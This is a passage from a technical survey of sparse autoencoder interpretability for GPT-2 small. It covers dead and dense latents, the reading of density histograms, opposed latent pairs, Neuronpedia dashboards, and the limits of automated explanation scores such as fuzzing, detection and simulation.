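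The plateau experiment gave a clearer result. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed each kind of activation towards random points and recorded how far it could move before the final layer changed by a fixed amount. Real activations were the most stable, structured ones were about as stable as random points, and baseline ones were the least stable. Reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference, so the difference must come mainly from which latents were combined and how strongly.

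Some combination of latents could still have a plateau. The structured method did not control for which latents usually occur together, nor did it closely match the angles between them. Giglemiani and colleagues also tested only layer 1, at the last token of ten-token prompts. But their results count against treating an activation as an arbitrary collection of dictionary entries.

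## Dead latents and dense latents

Some of a dictionary's latents never activate (dead latents), and a few activate on a third of all tokens or more (dense latents). Dead latents just reduce the number of usable latents in the dictionary. Dense latents are harder to judge, and researchers still disagree about whether they are faults of training or real features that are present nearly all the time.

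### Reading a density histogram

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to its L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the width. For Bloom's layer 8 dictionary, the average is 65.5 / 24,576, or about one token in 375.

Densities span several orders of magnitude, so researchers plot a histogram of their base-10 logarithms. A latent with zero density has no logarithm. The plotting code therefore adds a tiny constant, and all the dead latents pile up in one bar at the far left. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives Bloom's rules of thumb for the rest:

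| Position on the log scale | Density | Bloom's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bar at the far left | zero in the sample | dead; too many mean that the L1 penalty is too strong |
| From −5 or −4 up to −3 | up to one token in 1,000 | healthy; most latents should be here |
| Above −2 | more than one token in 100 | dense; a few are fine, such as one for tokens that begin with a space |

Bloom considered this histogram one of the most important things to get right when tuning an SAE. Avoiding both dead and dense latents was difficult, because a weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but tends to produce more dense ones.

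Dense latents are easy to overlook on such a plot because it counts latents, not activations. A latent active on 40% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 400 latents each active on one token in 1,000, but the plot counts it only once, in a bar too short to see.

For OpenAI's dictionaries, Gao and colleagues found a single, roughly bell-shaped peak on the log scale, which moves left as the dictionary gets wider at a fixed k. In Bloom's suite, the right-hand peak grows from layer to layer, and *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* suggests that this may be because later layers contain more features. The same report describes "dense features" as disappearing after layer 5, probably a mistake for dead features, which do disappear there.

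### Why latents die

A latent that is never active gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty can push a latent into this state, because it lowers the latent's activation a little each time the latent is active. If the latent doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to offset this, it can end up inactive on every input.

Dead latents do not recover without a countermeasure, so Bloom describes them as permanently lost capacity. During training, the encoder still computes a score for each of them on every token. Deleting them from a finished dictionary would not change any reconstruction, but the dictionary lacks the features they might have learned. Starting with a wider dictionary makes up for this but wastes more compute.

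Wider SAEs have more dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own test with two million latents, up to 90% died without countermeasures. With tied initialisation, the auxiliary loss or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell, so some dead latents became active again. Their GPT-2 dictionaries ended up with almost none, but the paper plots the proportions without listing them, so there is no exact published count to compare with Bloom's.

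### How many silent tokens make a latent dead?

A latent that is silent on a sample may only be rare. If a latent has density p and its activations are independent, the chance of seeing none in N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

This gives the following chances of wrongly calling a living latent dead:

| True density | 8,192 tokens | 3.1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
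| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 4% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 73% | 37% |

Sam Marks used the smallest sample, 8,192 tokens, when trying to replicate Bloom's results. Marks found slightly fewer living latents than Bloom had and suspected that the sample was the reason. Bloom agreed that it was far too small, since many latents have a density below one in 1,000. According to the table, a sample of this size starts to miss latents at densities nearer one in 10,000. But activations come in bursts. A Star Wars latent may be active dozens of times in one text and never in the next thousand, so small samples miss more latents than the formula predicts.

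Bloom's original dashboards used the 3.1 million tokens in the middle column. During training, OpenAI counts a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. A latent that activates about once in 10 million tokens is close to that threshold, and the auxiliary loss acts on it whenever it counts as dead. Gao and colleagues therefore treat one in 10 million as a rough minimum density, though the auxiliary loss has a small weight and may let some latents fall lower.

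How often a latent is active also depends on the kind of text. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, ran Bloom's layer 8 dictionary on text unlike its training data. A normally sparse latent for French loanwords was widely active on French Wikipedia. Another, which responds to islands and beaches in OpenWebText, was active on nested indentation in code. A latent that is dead on web pages could likewise be active on other kinds of text.

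### The dead latents in Bloom's suite

Bloom's post lists the percentage of living latents at each layer. Multiplying by the width of 24,576 gives approximate counts:

| Bloom's layer | Alive | Living latents | Dead latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.0% | 19,661 | 4,915 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 20,496 | 4,080 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 19,661 | 4,915 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 21,209 | 3,367 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 24,011 | 565 |
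| 5 | 99.7% | 24,502 | 74 |
| 6 to 11 | 100% | 147,456 | 0 |
| Whole suite | 93.9% | about 277,000 | about 17,900 |

Because of rounding, each layer's count could be off by about 12, so a layer listed at 100% may still have a few dead latents. The suite has 294,912 latents in all, and over 99% of the dead ones are in layers 0 to 4. The total number of dead latents is almost three quarters of the number of latents in one dictionary.

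The most likely reason for the dead latents in the early layers is that the dictionaries are wider than those layers need. If so, narrowing the dictionaries further would remove most of these dead latents. Layer 0 is harder to explain this way, because GPT-2's vocabulary has twice as many tokens as the dictionary has latents. But many of those tokens are very rare, and a latent that fires on only one of them could easily stay inactive for 20 million tokens, the point at which Bloom counted a latent as dead.

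Latents in early layers are also active less often, so more of them are likely to be close to dying. At layer 0 the densities add up to only 12.2, which means the average living latent is active on about one token in 1,600, compared with one in 375 at layer 8. Training dictionaries of several widths at each early layer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### The dense latents that recur at layer 8

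Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained in different ways. The same ones kept appearing:

| Share of tokens | What its strongest activations respond to |
| --- | --- |
| about 40% | being late in the passage |
| about 35% | being early in the passage, but not first |
| about 30% | the first token |
| about 20% | repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves |

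These four densities add up to 1.25. If they hold for the published dictionary with 32,768 latents and k = 32, these four latents account for about 4% of all activations.

The two position latents would apparently be active even more often if top-k did not cut off their weaker activations. The first-token latent activates strongly only on the first token, which is just 1.6% of the positions in a 64-token passage. About 95% of its activations are therefore weak ones on other tokens, where Gao and colleagues could see no pattern. They suspect interference, meaning that other vectors happen to point slightly along the first-token direction. Randomly chosen activations of the repetition latent also look unrelated to repetition. A short label such as "first token" therefore describes the strongest activations of these latents but not most of their activations.

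The first token has its own direction because its vector is very long at most layers. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention across the available tokens, and the long vector makes the first token a default target for attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues often found pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions among the ten densest latents. The first-token and repetition latents always seem to have such a partner, which is uninterpretable and less dense. They conjecture that these pairs result from failed optimisation, with the denser latent active where it should not be and its partner cancelling the mistake.

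The two latents could cancel only if both were active on the same token. But *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper on latents active on more than 10% of tokens, reports that most of them have an opposite that is never active at the same time. In OpenAI's dictionaries, two latents with exactly opposite encoder directions cannot both be active, because there is no encoder bias, so if one scores 3, the other scores −3. Cancellation is possible there only if the encoder directions are less opposed than the decoder directions. One could test the conjecture by counting how often both latents in a pair are active on the same token.

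### Training failures or features?

Researchers first treated dense latents mainly as a nuisance. Bloom's post describes them as generally uninterpretable but very helpful for reconstruction, and treats avoiding them as a goal of training. But Bloom also asked how anyone would know if some of the model's features really were dense.

Ordinary sparsity rules do little to prevent them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, pointed out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the average density. An L0 of 32 could come from 32,768 latents that are each active on one token in 1,024, or from 32 latents that are always active while the rest are dead. Top-k has the same blind spot. They added a term that grows with the square of the density, so that a latent with density p costs, up to a constant,

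p + p² / p₀

where p₀ sets the density at which the new term becomes important. If p₀ is 0.1, a latent active on one token in 1,000 costs only 1% more than before, but one active on 40% of tokens costs five times as much.

Smith and colleagues tested this on SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B IT. The new term removed nearly all the dense latents, made reconstruction slightly worse at equal L0, and changed the rest of the histogram little. When they weighted each latent's interpretability score by its density, interpretability stayed about the same or improved. Without this weighting, a few uninterpretable latents that are active all the time hardly affect the average.

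Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents is a good idea, because the penalty might break each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter raised a related objection that the dense latents could be the axes of a multidimensional feature, in which case splitting them would make the dictionary a less accurate description of the model even if the interpretability scores rose. The researchers accepted that something like this was plausible and presented the method as a proof of concept.

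The strongest evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They used top-k SAEs at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents:

1. Train an SAE and find the latents active on more than 10% of tokens.
2. Remove from the model's activations the whole subspace that these latents' directions span.
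3. Train a new SAE on what is left.
4. As a control, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and train a third SAE.

The SAE from step 3 had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the control still had many. Longer training did not change the number of dense latents, which settled early. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in step 3, so they must depend on something in that part of the residual stream.

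The evidence for the individual dense latents is weaker than the evidence for the subspace. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that training from a different random seed produces the same subspace but different dense latents. Sun and colleagues accept that some of these latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own directions.

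They looked for the roles of dense latents in Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and identified six kinds:

- **Position:** the distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence.
- **Context binding:** one of the main ideas in the current text, whatever that happens to be.
- **Nullspace:** directions that barely affect which token the model favours, though some of them regulate how confident the prediction is.
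- **Alphabet:** next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- **Meaningful words:** nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the".
- **Principal component:** the direction in which activations vary most.

The context-binding latents are the hardest to catalogue because they seem to have no fixed meaning. One opposed pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along each direction and asked a second model which of the pair's activating passages the output resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the second model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could still represent some general property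 too abstract to name.

The six kinds together cover less than half of the dense latents. Some of the others may be by-products of the SAE's decoder bias. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions align with this bias, and the workshop paper also reports unusually high similarity between dense latents and the bias. Such latents might be correcting a small constant error in the bias. Bloom had tried to avoid this problem by starting the bias at the geometric median.

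There is less evidence for GPT-2. Sun and colleagues trained a top-k SAE at its layer 11 and found that the dense latents also come in opposed pairs, but they ran the removal experiment and did nearly all the interpretation on Gemma 2 2B. The position latents at layer 8 are the best candidates for real dense features in GPT-2 small, since every token has a position and the model always needs it. Repeating the removal experiment on Bloom's or OpenAI's layers would be straightforward.

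*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), another workshop paper, also supports the view that dense latents are real features. It reports that dense latents align with the main directions of variance in the residual stream and that opposed pairs together reconstruct particular directions.

### Why one variable gets two latents

Dorrell offers an explanation of the pairs that does not assume optimisation failed. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the latent can move the reconstruction in only one direction from the decoder bias. Representing a quantity that varies in both directions around the bias therefore requires two latents with opposite directions.

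Whether this happens depends on where the bias ends up. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct one number per token exactly, with the smallest possible L1 penalty. The penalty is the sum of the distances from the bias to each number, which is smallest when the bias is at the median.

- **Mostly at the minimum: 0, 0, 0, 4, 6.** The median is 0, every other value lies above it, and one latent is enough. The cost is 4 + 6 = 10.
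- **Mostly above the minimum: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6.** With the bias at 0, one latent would do, at a cost of 15. With the bias at the median of 3, the cost is 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 8, but two opposed latents are needed.

Dorrell proves that a single such variable never needs more than two latents, and that with a weak penalty it switches from one to two when it is above its minimum more than half the time. Each of the two latents is then active on at most half of the tokens. The position latents at layer 8 fit this pattern. They are active on 40% and 35% of tokens, so they could be the two sides of one variable, although Gao and colleagues do not say that they point in opposite directions.

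The proof is for a single variable and an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, so it applies only loosely to OpenAI's top-k dictionaries and more closely to Bloom's. Dorrell also derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, one of which rules out a latent that is active only when another one is. Among about 3,700 of Bloom's layer 8 latents, no pair broke the conditions on OpenWebText. This gives no sign of badly failed training, though it does not prove that the dictionary is optimal.

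Dorrell and Sun et al. can both be right, because a dense variable can be real even if its split into two latents comes from the SAE. In that case, an inventory should list the pair as one entry, with the sign showing which side of the middle a token is on.

### Why a large k produces dense latents

Part of the reason is arithmetic. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens.

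A large k also favors using the same high-variance directions on every token. Latents cannot be negative, so each direction would need two latents pointing opposite ways. At k = 512, this strategy would use 1,024 latents, each active about half the time. At k = 32, it would cover only 32 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so choosing different latents for different tokens works better.

To detect such solutions, Gao and colleagues measured the average density of the 768 densest latents. At k = 512, where many latents were dense, the reconstruction error also depended much less on the width, as one would expect if a fixed set of directions accounts for most of the reconstruction. The latents were noticeably harder to interpret, and removing one affected a broader range of the model's predictions than at smaller k. Yet an automatic method that explains latents by the token patterns that activate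 them scored well in the narrowest dictionaries, because nearly any pattern predicts a latent that is active almost everywhere.

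## Neuronpedia dashboards as evidence of meaning

Researchers usually name a GPT-2 small latent after reading its dashboard, a page on the public website Neuronpedia. The design comes from Anthropic. Bloom's release, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, used Callum McDougall's reproduction of it, and Neuronpedia's pages have the same main parts. Most of a dashboard shows when the latent is active. One list covers its effect on the model's predictions, and the label at the top is another language model's guess at the latent's meaning.

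### The parts of a dashboard

Latent 1945 in Bloom's layer 1 dictionary is a simple case. It has two labels on Neuronpedia: "terms related to the action of reconstructing or rebuilding", by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "terms related to reconstruction processes", by GPT-4o mini. To build the latent's page, Neuronpedia runs GPT-2 small and the SAE on 24,576 passages of OpenWebText, each 128 tokens long, and records the latent's activation on every token.

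| Part of the page | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Top activations | the passages with the highest activations, with each token shaded by strength |
| Sampled intervals | passages drawn from lower bands of activation, down to the weakest |
| Histogram | how many tokens had each activation strength, leaving out zeros |
| Density | the share of all sampled tokens on which the latent was active |
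| Positive and negative logits | the ten tokens whose scores the latent raises most, and the ten it lowers most |
| Similar latents | those with the closest decoder directions, by cosine similarity |
| Explanation | a short label, which a language model usually writes from the top activations |
| Score | for some labels, how well a model can predict activations from the label, up to 100 |

The density of latent 1945 is 0.007%, or about one token in 14,000. The token scores come from a single multiplication, which the research group EleutherAI also used in a July 2024 post on automated explanations:

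token scores = W_U d

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and W_U is the matrix GPT-2 uses to turn its final vector into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens. For latent 1945, the highest scores are 1.48 for "reconstruction", 1.24 for "reconstruct" and 1.17 for "reconstructed". The token "rebuilt" scores lower (0.85), as do fragments with no obvious connection to reconstruction, such as "pse" (0.81) and "gobl" (0.77). The lowest score is −0.90, for "cius".

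The formula treats the decoder direction as if it went straight to the output. At Bloom's layer 1, eleven of the twelve blocks have yet to run, and any of them can read the direction and write something else. The formula also leaves out GPT-2's final rescaling, so it is better for ranking tokens than for predicting the size of an effect. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so an early-layer latent that detects the word "reconstruction" will tend to have "reconstruction" at the top of its list, whether or not GPT-2 predicts that word next.

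A latent from OpenAI's 32,768-latent dictionary for the stream after block 10 has a more mixed list of top tokens. Neuronpedia labels it "references to file paths and applications", and the top two tokens, a backslash (0.99) and "AppData" (0.95), fit that label. But four of the ten are Japanese characters, which the page displays as strings like "ãĥ¢". This dashboard also lists the coordinates of the residual stream with the largest entries in the decoder direction. The top three each account for 0.5% of the direction's total, compared with an average of 0.13% for the 768 coordinates, so no single coordinate stands for file paths.

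A reader can also type in any text and see how strongly a latent responds to each token. Anyone who recomputes activations elsewhere should begin each text with GPT-2's beginning-of-text marker. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed them for layer 8 latents on Neuronpedia's stored snippets. The median correlation with the site's values was 0.978 when the marker was included and 0.082 when it was left out. The correlation dropped because GPT-2 produces a very long vector for the first token, which was the first real word when there was no marker.

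As of November 2026, Neuronpedia hosts six releases of SAEs for GPT-2 small: Bloom's suite, OpenAI's suite of June 2024, OpenAI's MLP dictionaries (December 2023), a set for the attention layers (March 2024), the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues (May 2024) and a set by Bloom for studying feature splitting (July 2024). That month the site also added pages for individual MLP neurons and for ICA Lens, a release by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and others.

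### How much text a dashboard covers

The 24,576 passages of 128 tokens contain 3,145,728 tokens in total, which is plenty for a common latent but very little for a rare one. Suppose that 5% of a latent's activations have a different meaning from the rest. If activations were independent, the chance that the sample contained no example of this second meaning would be 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of times the latent activates in the sample.

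| Density | Expected activations | Chance of missing the second meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,146 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 | about 0 |
| 0.007% (latent 1945) | 220 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31 | 20% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 86% |

The true chances are higher because activations cluster. The 31 activations of a latent with density 1 in 100,000 might all come from three or four web pages, and what they have in common could be the topic of those pages. A histogram of 31 values also shows little of the distribution's shape.

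Wider dictionaries have more latents in this position. With k = 32, the average latent in OpenAI's dictionaries is active about 3,070 times in such a sample at a width of 32,768 and about 770 times at 131,072. A few dense latents pull up the average, so most are below it. The examples are also all web text, and none goes beyond the 128th token.

### Why the top examples mislead

For a latent with a density of one in 1,000, the 20 strongest examples are fewer than 1% of its activations in the sample. In the post, Bloom warned that maximally activating examples "can be very misleading" and suggested that newcomers look for misleading dashboards as a project. The dense latents at layer 8 are misleading in this way because their strongest activations have a clear pattern and most of the others do not.

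A bigger problem is that every example is one on which the latent is active. Gao and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI's earlier work on neurons. A feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still got a high score. Two quantities separate what is right and wrong with it:

recall = share of the latent's activations that the explanation covers

precision = share of the cases the explanation covers in which the latent is active

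Suppose a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and that this accounts for 50 of the 1,000 occurrences of "stop" in a sample. The explanation "stop" then has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%. Someone who reads only activating texts cannot discover the low precision, because those texts exclude the other 950 cases. They can type "stop the car" into the test box, but only if they think to check whether the words before "stop" might matter. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to become more severe as dictionaries get wider and latents more specific.

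An explanation can also be too narrow. If it says that a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", it may have high precision but miss "can't stop". EleutherAI found that explanations of features in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries were often too narrow when they were based only on the top examples. Using examples from the whole range of activations produced explanations that also fitted weaker activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the same change significantly improved scores for Gemma 2 9B. The sampled intervals on a dashboard therefore deserve at least as much attention as the examples at the top of the page.

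Gao and colleagues judged most latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries to be interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, which include weaker ones. One latent was active on a token that breaks a repeating pattern, and another was active inside quotation marks, especially in nested quotations. They also noticed that activation histograms often have several peaks, particularly in early layers. This could mean that the latent responds to different things at different strengths, so examples from each peak are worth comparing.

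### Explanations made of token patterns

Measuring precision requires checking an explanation against a lot of text, which was too expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a cheap method that explains a latent as a collection of short token patterns. It works like this:

1. Take up to 16 passages, chosen at random, that activate the latent.
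2. Shorten each one from the left for as long as the latent keeps at least half of its original activation.
3. Replace each remaining token with padding. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Insert padding at the beginning to check whether the latent depends on absolute position.
5. Measure recall on another 16 activating passages, and precision on the places where the patterns match.

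GPT-2's tokenizer splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". For a latent like the one above, N2G might therefore produce the pattern "'t stop", which matches "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not "stop the car".

Latents were generally easier to explain this way in wider dictionaries, at lower k, and in earlier layers of GPT-2 small. At equal width and similar L0, top-k SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs and slightly lower precision, at over 0.9 times. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that ReLU latents have more spurious activations, which top-k removes by setting weak activations to zero. The ReLU SAEs were OpenAI's baselines, not Bloom's SAEs, but the result is a reason to be more careful with the lower intervals on Bloom's dashboards.

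Precision and recall ignore how strongly a latent is active. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether GPT-2 could run on the explanations. At layer 8 they replaced every latent's activation with the value that its N2G patterns predicted, decoded the result and let the model continue. If s is the N2G value and a the true activation, they multiplied s by

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

which is the factor that brings the predictions closest to the true activations on average. It also penalises poor precision. If a pattern with value 1 matches ten tokens and the latent is active on only one of them, at strength 2, then c = 2/10. The simulated latent is active at 0.2 on all ten tokens, too weak in the right place and wrong in the other nine.

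In the best case, GPT-2 with simulated latents predicted text better than a bigram model, a weak baseline that uses only the current token. The wider and sparser dictionaries did best, but even they lost most of what the real reconstruction contributes. N2G can express only simple patterns, so part of the shortfall may come from the method rather than the latents.

EleutherAI later tried English explanations instead, using an SAE with 131,000 latents at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. About 50 of these latents are active on a given token. EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B each explanation with a passage and used it to predict whether the latent was active on the last token.

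- **Active latents:** it recognised 42% of them, or 34% when the explanations came from top examples only.
- **Inactive latents:** it recognised about 90%.
- **Activation strength:** its predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

A model that correctly rejects 90% of inactive latents still wrongly picks the other 10%, which is about 13,000 latents. If it also finds 21 of the 50 active ones, only about one in 600 of the latents it picks is active. EleutherAI estimates that explanations would have to rule out at least 99.9% of inactive latents to produce coherent text. Fully replacing the encoder with explanations almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

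### How automated scores work

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced using one model to explain a unit and another to test the explanation. Both labels of latent 1945 have the tag "oai_token-act-pair". According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, the explainer received OpenAI's default prompts and tokens paired with their activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than humans'.

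There are now three common ways to score an explanation. The costs are EleutherAI's July 2024 estimates for scoring a million latents with GPT-4o mini.

| Method | What the scorer must decide | Measure | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | how active the latent is on each token | correlation with the real activations | $4,700 |
| Detection | whether a passage activates the latent anywhere | balanced accuracy | $125 |
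| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it | balanced accuracy | $125 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating examples, so guessing scores 50%. EleutherAI drew activating examples from each tenth of the activation range. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the methods agree only partly. Fuzzing was much better at accepting correct marks than at rejecting wrong ones, which it "utterly" failed to do.

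All three can give a high score to an explanation that is too broad, because randomly chosen passages rarely resemble the ones that activate the latent. If a latent activates on "don't stop" but is explained as "stop", the test needs passages with "stop" in other contexts to reveal the error. EleutherAI suggested using passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions.

Raw accuracy can also overstate how good an explanation is. The explanation test in *SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, uses 14 passages, of which ten are random, two have top activations, and two are drawn in proportion to activation strength. If the latent is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge that always predicts inactivity is right in 10 of 14 cases, or 71%.

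### High scores without an explanation

Chen found a more serious problem in the fuzzing scores that Neuronpedia had stored for Bloom's layer 8 dictionary. Chen sampled 500 random latents, which had 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The activating examples were snippets of 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A scoring model can therefore answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation or the text.

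| How to answer | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 |
| "Yes" if the middle token is marked | 0.979 |
| A rule that only counts the marks | 0.969 |

Counting the marks can help tell activating snippets from non-activating ones because the activating snippets had 1.9 marks on average and the non-activating ones had 3.6. This contradicts Neuronpedia's description of the *eleuther_fuzz* score, in which both kinds have the same proportion of marks.

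The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the code had placed the marks in non-activating snippets at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the models across runs. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks are.

The language models do not seem to have used the middle-token shortcut. The middle token was unmarked in only 11 activating snippets, and three scorers each accepted 9 or 10 of them. These scorers also rejected all five non-activating snippets where the middle token was marked. The samples are too small to settle the matter, and the scorers may have used the number of marks.

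Chen then cut new 64-token passages at random points, so that position gave no clues, and had a commercial model, Jev, simulate the activations of 49 latents. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right explanations and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. So the explanations contain information about when latents are active, though the predictions account for only 11% of the variation in activations. Chen did not find that the shortcut changes which latents score best. A high fuzzing score on a dashboard is still weak evidence for a latent's label, because it is possible to get a high score without the label.

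### Latents from random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether good scores require a model that has learned anything. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They kept the trained token embeddings in one copy and randomised them in others. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

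Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and the random copies had overlapping scores, while the control was near chance. The random copies did relatively worse for smaller models such as Pythia-70M. GPT-2 small is near the small end of the range, so its scores might overlap less, but Heap and colleagues did not test it.

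A random model can produce sparse latents because text is already sparse. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties, most of them absent, such as whether a particular word is present, and D gives each property a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still recover z. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear layers of a random network may even make activations sparser.

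The usual reply is that these scores reflect the easiest latents. Latents that are active on one word are simple to explain, and a random model has plenty of them. In the random copies of Pythia-6.9B, for example, individual latents were active on "tasks", "small" or "Fest". Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this. The spread of each latent's activation over different tokens grew with depth in the trained model, while in the random copies latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores cannot show that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

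Some defenders add that a model with random weights would not yield latents for a token's position. But GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream before the first block, so an SAE might find such latents even if the weights were random.

Another control randomizes the SAE instead of the model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports fuzzing and detection scores of 0.55 and 0.54 for a top-k SAE with random weights, barely above chance. High scores therefore show that the SAE has learned some regularity, but it could be a regularity of the text that GPT-2 only passes on. Latent 1945 could be an example, since it is in an early layer and its four most promoted tokens are all forms of one word. Bloom's layer 5 latent for both thanks and apologies is a better candidate for something GPT-2 learned, because it groups words that do not look alike.

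### Wrong labels

Some of the explanations in Heap and colleagues' examples were clearly wrong when compared with the latents' top examples. One latent from a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation was about nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, but the examples shared only a string of letters, not a meaning.

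*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two labels on Neuronpedia with similar faults. One label was about web development instructions, but texts written to match it did not activate the latent, which responded to the programming language Dart. The other was "third-person singular verbs", but its latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to promote a new explainer, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found incorrect labels among the latents that best predicted the answers in its classification datasets.

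EleutherAI's experiments suggest that such errors are not rare in GPT-2 dictionaries. A language model wrote ten texts to match the explanation of each of 300 latents from one of OpenAI's wide dictionaries. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the ten texts activated the latent. Either the explanations left out necessary context or the language model failed to follow them. A reader can run the same test on any dashboard by writing a few sentences that fit the label and a few that nearly fit.

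Newer explanation methods produce different errors. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a method that gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak, the most activating token and the ten most promoted tokens. Its labels are short, such as "gather" for a latent in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary. But for a latent in one of OpenAI's dictionaries, the site stored "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions", which seems to be part of the explainer's intermediate reasoning.

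A bad label does not prove that a latent is meaningless. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent. They instead test whether a judge, given no explanation, can pick out the one passage that does not activate the latent from several that do.

### From activity to effect

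A description of exactly when a latent is active may still leave out what it does. One latent in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary has "boards" (1.12), "board" (0.95), "dash" (0.89) and "cam" (0.79) among its top tokens on Neuronpedia. This suggests that it is active on "dash" and helps GPT-2 complete "dashboard" and "dashcam". The label "the word dash" would describe its activations correctly but leave out this apparent effect on GPT-2's predictions.

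Some latents can't be explained from their activating texts. EleutherAI found one in a Pythia model that was active on assorted prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Llama 3 could explain it only when the prompt included the tokens the latent promotes, which were "her", "she" and "herself". An explanation like "promotes female pronouns" would score poorly in detection or fuzzing, because both test when a latent is active, not which tokens it promotes.

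A dashboard is good evidence of when a latent is active, at least on short passages of web text and for latents with a few hundred activations or more. It only suggests a hypothesis about what the latent represents, which the reader still has to test on near misses. The promoted tokens suggest a hypothesis about the latent's effect, and testing it requires changing the latent while GPT-2 runs. Gao and colleagues did this with a latent for profanity. When they held it at negative values, GPT-2 produced much less profanity, though it still copied swear words from the prompt.

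## Feature splitting and composite latents

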